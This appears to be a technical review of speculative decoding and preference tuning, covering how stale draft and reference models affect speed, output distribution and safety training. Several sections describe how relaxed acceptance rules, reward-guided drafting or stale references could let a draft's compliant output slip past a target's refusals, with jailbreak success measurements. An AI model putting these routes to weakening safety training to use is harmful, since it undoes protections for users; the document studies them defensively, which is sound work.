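Direct measurements on DPO-tuned or safety-tuned targets are scarce. The LLaMA 2 comparison comes closest, but it combines SFT, RLHF and safety training, so their effects can't be separated. To isolate the effect of DPO or safety training, researchers could fit a draft model to a chat model, apply only that training to the chat model, and measure the same draft again on ordinary and harmful requests. No published study appears to have done this.

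Safety training tends to change the opening of a reply to a harmful request more than the rest, so the target would probably reject most of a stale draft's proposals there, and the acceptance rate would recover once the refusal is under way. A retrained draft should do very well on stock refusals because they are highly predictable.

The effect on average speed could still be small. Suppose the draft model gains 3 tokens per check on most traffic but only 1.2 on refusals, and that refusals make up 2% of all generated tokens. The overall average would then be 2.91 tokens per check. An engineer could easily mistake that 3% drop for noise, even though refusals would be generated at well under half their former speed. Preference tuning that changes the style of every answer would slow down all traffic, which would be easier to notice.

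Style may matter more than its share of the text suggests. Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, with two small draft models that had not been trained on its outputs. Rejections clustered on words such as "wait", "however" and "check". With a draft from another model family, the acceptance rate on these words was 44%, compared with at least 93% for numbers and operators. Chat tuning also tends to change discourse markers, so it may affect the tokens that draft models already predict least accurately.

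### The disagreement over reinforcement learning

Because generating practice answers takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning, many groups have measured how a draft model performs as the target changes. They disagree about why acceptance falls. Their experiments mostly used automatically checked mathematics or programming tasks, and did not include preference tuning or safety training.

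Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with a fixed EAGLE-3 draft, and the acceptance length fell over 100 training steps. They attribute the fall to staleness, because the draft had learned from an earlier version of the target. The fall alone doesn't prove this, since it could also have happened if the target had become less predictable.

Li and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. Their draft was a multi-token prediction head, a small module built into the target that predicts several tokens ahead. Acceptance fell by 1.2 points for the first proposed token, 2.6 for the second and 3.5 for the third. They used the early part of each run to estimate how acceptance length changes with the target's entropy, predicted the later change from that estimate, and attributed the rest to mismatch. Entropy explained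 almost all of the decline under rejection sampling, but both entropy and mismatch contributed under greedy drafting.

Entropy limits greedy drafting directly, since acceptance can never exceed the probability of the target's most likely token. Under rejection sampling, a perfect draft would have an acceptance rate of 1 at any entropy. Acceptance still declines in practice, and the team's explanation is that a small draft trained in the usual way makes an error of similar size on each plausible token. If it is off by 0.04 on each, the total variation distance is 0.04 with two plausible tokens and 0.10 with five.

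This means that entropy and mismatch are not fully separate. The entropy effect is still a difference between draft and target, one that grows when the target has more options. The estimate also comes from steps in which the target's weights were already changing, so it may include some staleness.

Even so, there is good evidence that entropy affects acceptance on its own. In *Breaking Entropy Bounds*, acceptance rose during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mainly because entropy dropped sharply. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports the same pattern for a draft that is a lower-precision copy of the target, so it should not go stale in the usual way. The draft's acceptance length grew as training concentrated the target's probabilities on fewer tokens.

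Draft type does not explain the disagreement. Iso and colleagues also used a fixed EAGLE-3 draft with a Qwen model of similar size on mathematics, yet their draft continued to speed up generation. In one of their two settings, the target's accuracy on a competition benchmark rose from about 3% to about 33%, so the target had changed a great deal. Generation over the whole run was still about 1.8 times as fast as without drafting.

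The acceptance rule probably explains part of the slowdown. Suppose a target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the draft matches it, and training then swaps the target's probabilities. Rejection sampling would still accept 98% of the old draft's tokens. At temperature 0, where only the target's top choice is accepted, the old draft's token would go from always accepted to always rejected. Meng's measurements show the same contrast without any training. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the average acceptance probability under rejection sampling fell only from 0.927 to 0.915, while the rate at which the draft's token matched the target's top choice fell from 0.917 to 0.836.

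*ReSpec* gives the rejection sampling rule, but its experiments may have used greedy drafting, since its software builds on SGLang, a serving program to which Li and colleagues later contributed a rejection sampling implementation. If so, the two results would be easier to reconcile. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because *GrowMTP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used rejection sampling with a model that came with its own prediction head, and updating the head during training still made generation 1.36 times as fast as leaving it fixed.

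The best-supported explanation is how well the draft model suited the task at the start. Iso and colleagues compared a draft trained on general chat with one trained on the target's own answers to the math problems used in reinforcement learning. The figures show speed relative to ordinary generation for a target that started as a base model.

| Draft's training data | Fixed during reinforcement learning | Updated during reinforcement learning |
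|---|---|---|
| General chat | 1.51× | 1.63× |
| Target's answers to the training problems | 1.77× | 1.78× |

Updating barely helped the draft that already suited the task, but it recovered nearly half of the difference for the chat draft. Much of the apparent staleness may therefore come from using a draft that never suited the task. The same could be true in *GrowMTP*, which argues that a head trained for general use wastes capacity on text that never appears in a particular training run.

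The size of each update probably also matters. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that acceptance falls when the target changes quickly, as it does early in training or after large updates. None of these experiments varied update size alone, so we don't know how much of the disagreement it explains. Reward also fell in Chen and colleagues' runs with a fixed draft, and a target whose training is going wrong may be unusually hard for a draft to predict.

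The disagreement is partly about small effects. If each of three proposed tokens started with an 80% chance of acceptance, the drops that Li and colleagues measured would cut the average number of tokens per check from 2.95 to 2.86, or about 3%. This is much smaller than the losses after domain fine-tuning, as the sparse changes from reinforcement learning would suggest.

### Ways to repair the draft

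The choice of training data matters when engineers retrain the draft. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, retraining the whole draft on public mathematics data gave an acceptance length of 4.37 on GSM8K. For a version of the draft that needed less compute, replacing the published solutions with ones written by the new target raised the acceptance length from 4.40 to 4.83. The draft has to predict what the target will write, and published solutions are often worded differently from the target's.

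*AngelSpec* (2026) also reports that training a built-in prediction head on the target's own answers raised average acceptance from 52.8% to 66.4%, with nearly all of the gain at the second and third proposed tokens. The training also taught the head to predict several steps ahead, which may account for part of the gain.

Training an adapter takes less time than retraining the whole draft. Lin and colleagues froze the old draft's main component and added a small new one, along with a gate that sets how much weight each receives. The gate gave 59% of the weight to the old component on general requests and 70% to the new one on mathematics. Training took 2.0 hours instead of 5.1 and updated 127 megabytes of parameters instead of 462. The adapted draft reached a longer acceptance length than a draft trained from scratch, 4.79 against 4.22. Retraining the whole draft on the same target-written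 data gave 4.82, so the adapter's main advantage over full retraining is that it needs less training. The method works best when the old and new targets are closely related, as a model normally is before and after alignment.

Some teams train the draft alongside the target during reinforcement learning, as the developers of Intern-S2-Preview did. The target already computes probabilities for the proposed tokens when it checks them, so the draft can learn from these with little extra computation. Chen and colleagues' system does this while giving more weight to answers with a high reward. On a 14-billion-parameter model, training ran 1.48 times as fast as with no drafting, and scheduling improvements raised this to 1.78. In work by He and colleagues, the draft head started from random weights and was trained entirely during the run, ignoring proposals that came after the first rejection in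 each check. Its acceptance length grew from 1.00 to 2.91. *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) found that retraining the draft once every ten steps was enough.

The Qwen team instead prepared the draft before reinforcement learning. Standard training minimises cross-entropy, which penalises errors that have little effect on acceptance. The team trained the draft to minimise total variation distance directly, over several proposed tokens at once. Before reinforcement learning, this raised acceptance from 75.1% to 83.1% on software engineering tasks and from 75.0% to 78.0% on mathematics. During reinforcement learning, the fixed draft's acceptance length stayed almost steady as entropy changed. Updating the draft further brought no significant gain, and updating it with cross-entropy made it worse.

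How well this repair works depends on the acceptance rule. Under greedy drafting, the new training objective changed acceptance by less than 0.3%. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives separate objectives for two cases. When the target samples its tokens, the objective also maximises the overlap between the draft's and target's distributions. When the target always takes its most likely token, the draft learns to give that token as much probability as possible, for several tokens in a row.

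Li and colleagues warn that preparing the draft in advance works only while the target's entropy stays within the range the draft saw in training. They recommend updating the draft during reinforcement learning if the target moves well outside that range. Their method was designed for gradual changes, and nobody has shown that it would work for a change as large as the one from Qwen2.5-7B to its mathematics version.

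After a target model has finished preference tuning or safety training, the better-tested way to update its draft model is to train an adapter or retrain the whole draft on the target's own answers, although the tests so far have used domain fine-tunes. The requests used to generate those answers should include some that the target now refuses. Otherwise, the draft would learn the target's new style on ordinary requests but keep predicting compliance where the target refuses.

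## Can a stale draft model change what the user receives?

A stale draft model can change the text of an answer only if the software departs from the exact checking rule, either by mistake or because its designers loosened the rule to gain speed.

### Why exact checking preserves the target's output

As before, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the target and the draft give to token x, and a is the acceptance rate. A token can reach the output in two ways. The draft may propose it and the software accept it, which happens with probability min(p(x), q(x)). Otherwise, the software rejects the draft's proposal, with probability 1 − a, and draws x as the replacement. It draws from the probability that the draft left uncovered, p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These leftovers add up to 1 − a, so the chance of drawing x is its own leftover divided by 1 − a. The total probability of x is

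min(p(x), q(x)) + (1 − a) × [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] / (1 − a) = p(x).

The draft's probabilities cancel out. The proof also covers greedy drafting, where q is 1 for the proposed token and 0 for the rest. The table applies the proof to the three-token example, where the target has been tuned towards B but the draft still matches the old target.

| Token | Target | Stale draft | Accepted from draft | Added after rejection | Output | Output with shortcut |
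|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The target would accept only 17% of the proposals from a far worse draft model with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, but the output probabilities would still be 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07.

The last column shows a shortcut in which the software draws the replacement from the target's full distribution instead of the leftovers. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as approximate but widely used. The shortcut shifts the output towards the draft, raising A's share from 0.17 to 0.25, so some of the behaviour that tuning removed comes back.

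The chain rule of probability extends the proof to whole answers. The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on. Exact checking gives each token the same probability as the target model would, given the text so far, so the whole answer also has the same probability as under the target model. The software has to discard everything after a rejected token because both models computed the later probabilities for text that included that token.

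*Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the software must do for this guarantee to hold when drafts are copied from earlier text. It must accept and resample tokens correctly, use fresh randomness at each position, and check after every token whether the answer should end. Any rule that adjusts the target's probabilities must also use the correct preceding text. The guarantee concerns probabilities, so two runs with the same random seed can still produce different answers. At temperature 0 the target has only one possible answer, so the text should be identical apart from differences caused by rounding.

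### A safety test at temperature zero

Kadadekar's experiment with a draft trained on reversed preferences was part of a larger test of whether a draft's unsafe behaviour can reach the output. Kadadekar ran the same 953 prompts through the target alone and through speculative decoding, using three pairs of Llama and Qwen models in vLLM. The prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around safety training), social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. A screen named TAIS compares the paired answers in three ways.

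The first is a byte-by-byte comparison of the text, and the second is an equivalence test with a margin of 3 percentage points. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference because the sample is small. An equivalence test has to rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction, so a small sample makes it harder to pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the common version, which passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. An interval from −2 to +2 points therefore passes and one from −8 to +8 fails, although neither shows a significant difference.

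The third check uses Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. TAIS requires h to be below 0.1. The largest change Kadadekar found in refusals of harmful requests was a fall from 79% to 78%, which gives an h of 0.024.

When run on its own, the reversed-preference draft refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft. Yet swapping one for the other changed none of the 4,006 outputs.

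Swapping the draft changed nothing, but speculative outputs matched the target-only outputs in only 90.66% of 2,859 pairs. The differences therefore seem to come from turning speculation on rather than from what the draft proposed. Kadadekar attributes them to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. Of the 267 answers that differed, 10 received a different label from the safety classifier.

The equivalence results are weaker evidence than the byte comparison. Kadadekar reports a minimum detectable effect of 7.4 to 8.3 points per model pair, so the test could miss a real shift of several points. In a comparison of two number formats, one Qwen pair differed by 2.7 points on the jailbreak prompts and still passed. Passing with that difference would require an uncertainty of less than 0.3 points, which is implausible for 120 prompts. Kadadekar also chose the cutoff for h after seeing the data and acknowledges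 this as a weakness, though the largest refusal effect would pass a much stricter cutoff. The Qwen targets refused 97% or 98% of harmful requests, which left little room to detect an increase in refusals.

The experiment covered only temperature 0 and one serving engine, and it left out drafts that propose trees of alternatives, such as EAGLE's. Other studies address only the temperature gap. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated with speculation at temperature 1 with a similar number generated without it, and found no detectable difference in token frequencies. Kaplan generated answers to 220 prompts at temperature 0.7 and had a language model rate them on a seven-point scale. For a Qwen model, exact speculation changed the average rating by 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. For a Llama model, the change was −0.14, with an interval from −0.27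 to −0.01. The Llama result could be chance, but a small software fault could also produce it.

### Rounding and software faults

Rounding differs because the target checks several tokens in one pass, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. *Lossless but Not Free* reports that this alone could shift the raw scores on one system by about 0.1, enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. A different token can then alter the rest of the answer.

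*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) isolated the effect of numerical precision by having a model draft for itself. On 1,190 prompts at temperature 0, speculative output matched ordinary output 45% of the time in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps few digits, 87% in FP16, which keeps more, and 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. In BF16, outputs matched 88% of the time for English grammar correction but only 12% for English stories, where many continuations are about equally good. Scores on standard tasks did not decline systematically.

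Rounding can affect output quality. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) cites earlier work in which early rounding differences shifted a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%. But those differences came from changes in hardware and batch size, and rounding has no built-in bias toward the draft model's output.

Software faults can be more systematic. Ding and colleagues tested rules that adjust the target's probabilities, such as a minimum answer length. In llama-cpp-python, a library for running models locally, the minimum-length rule counted draft tokens that the target had not yet checked, so it could let an answer end too early. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a watermarking rule kept draft tokens in its running memory even after the target rejected them. On tiny test models, these two faults changed the output distribution by a total variation distance of at least 0.15 and 0.64, respectively.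 In an old version of vLLM, the check on draft tokens ignored some of the operator's settings, including lists of banned words, and let through text they should have blocked.

These tests used drafts copied from earlier text rather than generated by a draft model, and mostly ran on tiny models with random weights, so they don't show how often users are affected. They do show how a draft could affect the output even when the acceptance formula is correct. For example, if a banned-word list doesn't apply to drafted tokens, whether a banned word gets through depends partly on whether the draft proposes it.

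Exact speculation can help find such faults because it should not change the distribution of outputs. Kaplan found two defects this way during development. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) similarly compared outputs at temperature 0 and found that two implementations had lost synchronisation between requests in the same batch.

### Why did rewards fall in *ReSpec*?

Chen and colleagues report that speculation can also damage a model during reinforcement learning. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a fixed EAGLE-3 draft, its reward fell below that of a run without speculation after about 100 updates. On a separate validation test, it scored between 0.06 and 0.2, compared with about 0.4 with their own system. They saw a similar decline with a 3-billion-parameter model, and unstable or declining scores with a 14-billion-parameter model.

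Their explanation is that the draft biases the practice answers. They accept that the checking rule gives each token the right distribution, but argue that errors build up over several tokens. When the ratio p/q is multiplied along a drafted sequence, the variance of the product grows exponentially with the sequence's length.

With exact checking, the chain rule implies that a stale draft model cannot change the distribution of finished answers, because the replacement tokens make up exactly for what the rejections remove. The variance describes how unevenly the software accepts drafts, which affects speed but not that distribution.

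Three runs on Qwen2.5-7B help narrow down the cause. With the fixed draft, reward began to fall around step 125 and collapsed by about step 175. When Chen and colleagues updated the draft on all the practice answers equally, reward collapsed sooner, by about step 150. When they gave high-reward answers more weight in the draft's training, reward kept rising. Under exact checking, the draft's training could have affected only the speed.

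Rounding is a poor explanation, since all three runs would have had about the same amount of it. A deliberately relaxed acceptance rule would let the draft influence the answers, but the paper gives the exact rule. If the software used greedy drafting instead, the output would still be exact.

An implementation fault is more plausible. For example, the resampling shortcut would let a poor draft pull practice answers away from the target's distribution, and the target would then train on those answers. But this doesn't easily explain why the updated draft did worse than the fixed one, since updating should have kept the draft closer to the target and so reduced the bias.

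Reinforcement learning often varies from one run to the next, so chance could explain the order in which the two runs collapsed. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because similar trouble appeared at three model sizes. The best guess is therefore a software fault plus some random variation between runs, but the published results do not establish this.

In the NVIDIA experiments by Iso and colleagues, a target trained with a fixed draft of the same type still improved greatly, so the problem is not general. To test whether generation is at fault, researchers could freeze one of the *ReSpec* targets partway through training, generate many answers with and without speculation, and compare the average rewards. If the averages differed by more than chance would explain, the fault would be in generation. Otherwise, they would need to repeat the training runs with different random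 seeds.

### What happens when designers loosen the check

Exact checking rejects many harmless tokens. *SelfJudge* (2025) gives the example of a target model that would write "It is a strong instrument" and rejects a draft that begins "It's". Several methods accept such differences to run faster, which lets the draft model affect the answer.

Threshold methods, of which "typical acceptance" is the best-known family, accept a drafted token if the target model assigns it a high enough probability. In the three-token example, suppose the software rejects only tokens to which the target gives less than 10%. The stale draft proposes A half the time, and A always passes because the target gives it 17%, so A's share of the output rises from 17% to at least 50%. If A began a compliant answer and B began a refusal, the old draft would undo much of the effect of safety training on that request.

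Kadadekar found no safety loss from vLLM's version of typical acceptance at temperature 0, but the rule can differ little from exact checking at that setting.

*Alignment-Augmented Speculative Decoding with Alignment Sampling and Conditional Verification* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts the threshold to the target's uncertainty and copies drafts mainly from the prompt. Compared with always choosing the most likely token, the method raised Llama 3.1's average score on eight tasks from 44.7 to 48.0. Qwen2.5-32B's average rose from 39.7 to 40.6, but both its code completion scores fell, one from 60.9 to 58.7. Text copied from a relevant document can improve an answer, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of a stale draft model.

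Kaplan also tested a lenient acceptance rule and judged its output equivalent to the full model's, within 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. But the draft model was a compressed copy of the target, so their outputs rarely differed in important ways. Kaplan found that the target's certainty about a token barely predicts how much a substitution will matter. Replacing a comma may be harmless where replacing an equally certain digit makes the answer wrong, and a probability threshold can't distinguish these cases.

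Judge-based methods try to make that distinction. *Judge Decoding* (2025) introduced a small trained module that decides whether a drafted token is good enough, and *Fuzzy Speculative Decoding for a Tunable Accuracy-Runtime Tradeoff* (2025) describes the method's performance loss as minimal. In *SelfJudge*, the module reads the target's internal state, and a token passes if either the module or the ordinary check accepts it. The paper says this keeps the ordinary check's guarantee, but the guarantee fails whenever the module accepts a token that the ordinary check would have rejected. The module also depends on the target. If developers retune the target, its internal state may change, and a stale module could accept the wrong tokens.

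Other methods judge whole steps of reasoning. In SpecReason, the target model scores each of the draft model's steps from 0 to 9 and rewrites those that score too low. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SpecReason with exact speculation on seven kinds of jailbreak and on GSM8K.

| Target and method | Jailbreak success | GSM8K accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00× |
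| Exact speculation | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.38× |
| SpecReason | 0.67 | 0.93 | 2.14× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B alone | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.00× |
| Exact speculation | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.70× |
| SpecReason | 0.57 | 0.90 | 1.81× |

Exact speculation left jailbreak success almost unchanged, as the proof predicts. SpecReason increased it by 2 and 6 points across the two models. The change for Qwen could easily be noise, since some attacks became more successful and others less. The largest increase for any attack was on DeepSeek, where the success rate of one that hijacks the model's reasoning rose from 0.46 to 0.74. Both models were less accurate with SpecReason, but DeepSeek also lost 4 points of accuracy with exact speculation, so part of its drop may come from noise or a fault.

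None of these drafts had been fitted to an earlier version of its target. A stale draft might do more damage, because a step in the target's old style can be coherent and factually correct while giving help that the new version would refuse to give. SpecReason's scoring instructions cover qualities such as correctness and logic, so such a step could score well.

In reward-guided speculative decoding, a separate process reward model scores each reasoning step from the draft to determine whether to keep it (*SPECS*, 2025). The target takes over when the score is low. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) assumes that, at every step, the target's average reward is at least as high as the draft's. Safety training could break this assumption. If the reward model scores only progress towards a solution, a draft that starts solving a harmful request may outscore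 a target that declines. The software would then keep the draft's step without running the target, so the target's safety training would have no effect on that step.

### Disagreement as a safety signal

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) deliberately lets the draft model influence the output. The draft is a small model trained to switch to a refusal even after a harmful answer has begun, and it shares control of the output with a larger model that lacks this training. The two models usually agree on ordinary requests. On harmful ones, the large model may comply while the small one refuses, so frequent disagreement suggests that a request is harmful.

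Over every seven tokens, the software measures the "match ratio", the share of output tokens that came from the small model's accepted proposals. When the ratio is high, it samples mostly from tokens that both models rank highly, and for Llama 2 it gives the small model 30% of the weight. When the ratio is low, it considers the top tokens of either model and raises the small model's weight to 80%.

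The test used attacks that supply the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Their success rate fell from 32% to 5% for Llama-2-13B-chat and from 69% to 10% for Vicuna. Llama also generated each token in 71% of the usual time, but its GSM8K math score fell from 32.3 to 26.5. In a separate test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama, wrongful refusals rose only slightly, from 20.0% to 20.8%.

The match ratio measures disagreement of any kind, so retuning either model can change what a given ratio indicates. If developers retuned the large model to write in a different style, the two models would disagree more on harmless requests, and the software could give the small model most of the control when there is no danger. That would make answers worse as well as slower. On Vicuna, the defence was weaker than two alternatives against some other jailbreaks, and the researchers suggest that a difference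 in conversational style between the two models may explain this. They also had to choose different weights for Vicuna than for Llama 2, so a retuned model may well need new settings too.

If safety training instead teaches the large model to refuse the same attacks, the ratio will stay high on harmful requests. This does no harm while both models refuse, but a high ratio would no longer mean that a request is safe.

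Retuning the small model is riskier. Engineers usually fix a slow draft model by training it on the target's answers. Here, that could teach the small model to comply wherever the large one does, which would raise the ratio on the harmful requests where it should fall. An engineer watching only the acceptance rate would mistake this for an improvement.

One of their experiments hints at the problem. They raised the small model's weight in the normal mode from 30% to 60%, which makes the combined output more like the small model's. The success rate of the 20-token attack on the smaller Llama model rose from 5.8% in the main results to 8.2%, and they suggest that a higher match ratio on some harmful requests caused this. The evidence is mixed, because two other attacks became slightly less successful, and they didn't retune either model. After retuning either one, engineers would need to measure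 the match ratio again on both harmful and harmless requests and reset the threshold. If the ranges for harmful and harmless requests overlapped, no threshold would separate them, and the system would need another way to detect danger.

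## When does a reference model stop being a valid reference?

A reference model becomes outdated when developers change the model they start training from but keep the old reference or numbers they computed from it. Unlike a draft model, which is useful only while it resembles its target, a reference doesn't become outdated as training proceeds, because preference tuning is meant to move the trained model away from it. Even an up-to-date reference can be a poor one if it gives almost no probability to the answers people want.

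### The DPO loss and its first step

In DPO, a model's margin on a pair of answers is the logarithm of the probability it gives the preferred answer, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the rejected one. A positive margin means that the model favours the preferred answer. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × (policy margin − reference margin)),

where the policy is the model in training and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training pushes the policy's margin up, with a strength proportional to

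weight = σ(−β × (policy margin − reference margin)).

At the first step, the policy is normally an exact copy of the reference. The two margins are then equal on every pair, so the loss should be −ln σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693, and the weight should be 0.5. Rounding and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) can cause small deviations. A larger deviation means the policy and the reference are different models, or the software prepared the text differently for each.

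Suppose a company computes the reference margins once and stores them so that it doesn't have to run the reference model during training. It then safety-trains its model and starts another round of DPO from the new version, but reuses the stored margins. In one pair, the preferred answer is a refusal. The old model had a margin of −20, which favours complying, and the new model has a margin of +10, which favours refusing. The table uses β = 0.1, and its last row shows an error in the other direction.

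| Source of the reference margin | Reference margin | β × difference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model (correct) | +10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Old model, stored | −20 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Another old model, stored | +40 | −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

With the stored margin of −20, the pair has less than a tenth of the influence it should have on training. The low loss can be mistaken for success, even though the model has learned nothing yet in this round. Differences this large are plausible because margins add up over whole answers, so a change of 0.1 nats per token comes to 30 nats over a 300-token answer.

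Engineers should check the loss on individual pairs as well as the average. If 78.5% of pairs had a loss of 0.049 and the rest had a loss of 3.049, the average would be 0.69, even though every pair's loss was wrong.

In RLHF, the equivalent check is that the KL divergence from the reference starts at zero. A stale reference could do more damage there, because the ideal result of RLHF is the reference's distribution reweighted by the reward, regardless of which model training started from. If the reference predates safety training and the reward model gives refusals and compliant answers similar scores, the ideal new model would comply with harmful requests about as often as the old reference did. Real training may stop well short of that, but the KL penalty pushes the model in that direction. Published experiments vary the reference's quality rather than its age, so we don't know how much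 safety training a stale reference would undo.

### How the wrong reference changes the implicit reward

A model trained with DPO also defines a reward for any answer y, known as the implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × ln[policy(y) / reference(y)].

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) note in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the implicit reward is zero for every answer when the policy is the reference. If someone uses reference B instead of the correct reference A, the implicit reward changes by β × ln[A(y) / B(y)]. The policy cancels out, so anyone who has both references can compute the error exactly and subtract it.

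In the refusal example, the error raises the reward gap between the two answers by 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 3. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of g means people choose the preferred answer with probability σ(g). The correct gap of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, while a gap of 3 corresponds to 95%. A monitoring chart would show a strongly learned preference before training began, and a system that used the implicit reward to steer generation would have the same error.

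### References that rank answers badly

A reference can pass the first-step check and still give poor results. In RLHF, the ideal policy's margin is the reference's margin plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference favours the rejected answer strongly enough, this sum is negative and the ideal policy still favours that answer, but DPO keeps pushing the margin up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude that the two methods optimize different objectives on such pairs. They report that 45.5% of pairs are of this kind for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1.

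That percentage depends on the scale of the rewards. The average reward gap divided by β was 0.20, so the gap itself was only 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose the preferred answer 50.5% of the time, which seems too close to indifference. With an average gap of 1, equivalent to a 73% preference, the share of pairs would fall to roughly 37%, which is still a lot. This estimate assumes bell-shaped margins with the reported standard deviation of 47.

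Answer length also affects the number of negative margins. Jang (2024) points out in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* that a longer answer has a lower total log-probability, whatever its quality. Many negative margins may therefore occur only because the preferred answer was longer.

The phrase "different objectives" also overstates how sharply the regime's boundary separates DPO from RLHF. The two differ outside the regime too when each pair has a single label, because DPO's objective always improves as the margin grows, while RLHF has a finite target. If many people labelled each pair and sometimes disagreed, DPO's ideal margin would match RLHF's on both sides of the boundary. The 45.5% is better read as the share of pairs on which RLHF's ideal policy would favour the rejected answer.

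Yang and colleagues also made the reference worse on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from part of the data, then preference-tuned the resulting model on the remaining pairs. They compared DPO with their own method, CPO, which makes the policy's margin exceed the reference's by an amount that depends on the pair. The last two columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the answers with those of a GPT-4 model.

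| Data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs in the regime | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did better, although its score also fell from the 34.0% it reached without corruption. DPO's score did not fall steadily as the corruption increased. Its uncorrupted score of 25.1% came from a different judge, so the size of its drop is uncertain. The policy also started from the corrupted model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad reference from that of a bad starting point. A direct test would start every run from the same good model and change only the reference.

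### Premature satisfaction

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how DPO can stop learning from a pair too early, which it calls "premature satisfaction". Suppose β is 1 and the reference margin is −3. Once training has raised the policy's margin to −1, which is 2 above the reference's, the pair's weight in training has fallen to 0.119. The pair now has little effect, even though the policy still favours the rejected answer. Without a reference, the weight would depend only on the policy's margin and would still be 0.73.

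The example uses a much larger β than their experiments, which used 0.01 or 0.1. At β = 0.1, a reference margin of −3 barely matters, since the weight is still 0.43 when the policy's margin reaches zero. With a reference margin of −47, one standard deviation in the data that Yang and colleagues used, the weight at that point would be 0.009. Premature satisfaction is therefore mainly a problem for pairs that the reference ranks very badly.

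Jang found something similar in practice. After DPO, the average margin per token fell on the 20% of evaluation pairs that the reference model had ranked worst, which were the pairs that most needed to improve.

A better reference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues measured the margins of three versions of Llama-3-8B, including one already tuned with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference. Even that version had negative margins on about 45% of pairs. Some of those negative margins may be correct, because the pair's label may be wrong. DPO's low weight is useful in that case, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy could amplify labeling errors.

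A poor DPO result doesn't prove that the reference was at fault. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers, a reference that gives each the same probability, and unlimited, correctly generated preference data. The model has only one adjustable parameter, and most of the comparisons are between the second-best and worst answers. DPO makes the second-best answer more likely and the best one less likely, and the average reward falls below the reference's.

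### Should alignment come before distillation?

Developers of small models often distil a large model and then preference-tune the student, using the student itself as the reference model. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for preference-tuning before distillation. A student tends to keep its teacher's common behaviours and lose rare ones, and they argue that preference tuning then has trouble restoring the rare ones.

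They give two reasons. The first is that a model that almost never produces the wanted behaviour gives training almost nothing to reward. The second is that DPO's gradient vanishes, but this doesn't hold at the start of training. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so their margins cancel and the gradient's weight is 0.5. They argue that a reference which gives the preferred answer a tiny probability has a hugely negative margin, and that this drives the weight to nearly zero even if the policy's own margin is about zero.

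The pair has a gradient at the start of training, but it shrinks too early. With a reference margin of −40 and β = 0.7, the value they used for language models, the gradient's weight is only 0.03 once the policy's margin has risen by 5, to −35, so the pair stalls far from the right ranking.

Their argument about the RLHF penalty also needs correcting. The penalty on an answer becomes infinite if the reference's probability approaches zero while the policy's stays fixed, but the policy starts with the same tiny probability. At β = 0.7, a reward advantage of 8 multiplies an answer's odds by about 92,000, so ideal tuning would raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 8%. The practical obstacle is that the model would initially produce the behaviour only about once in a million answers, so the first of their two reasons is stronger.

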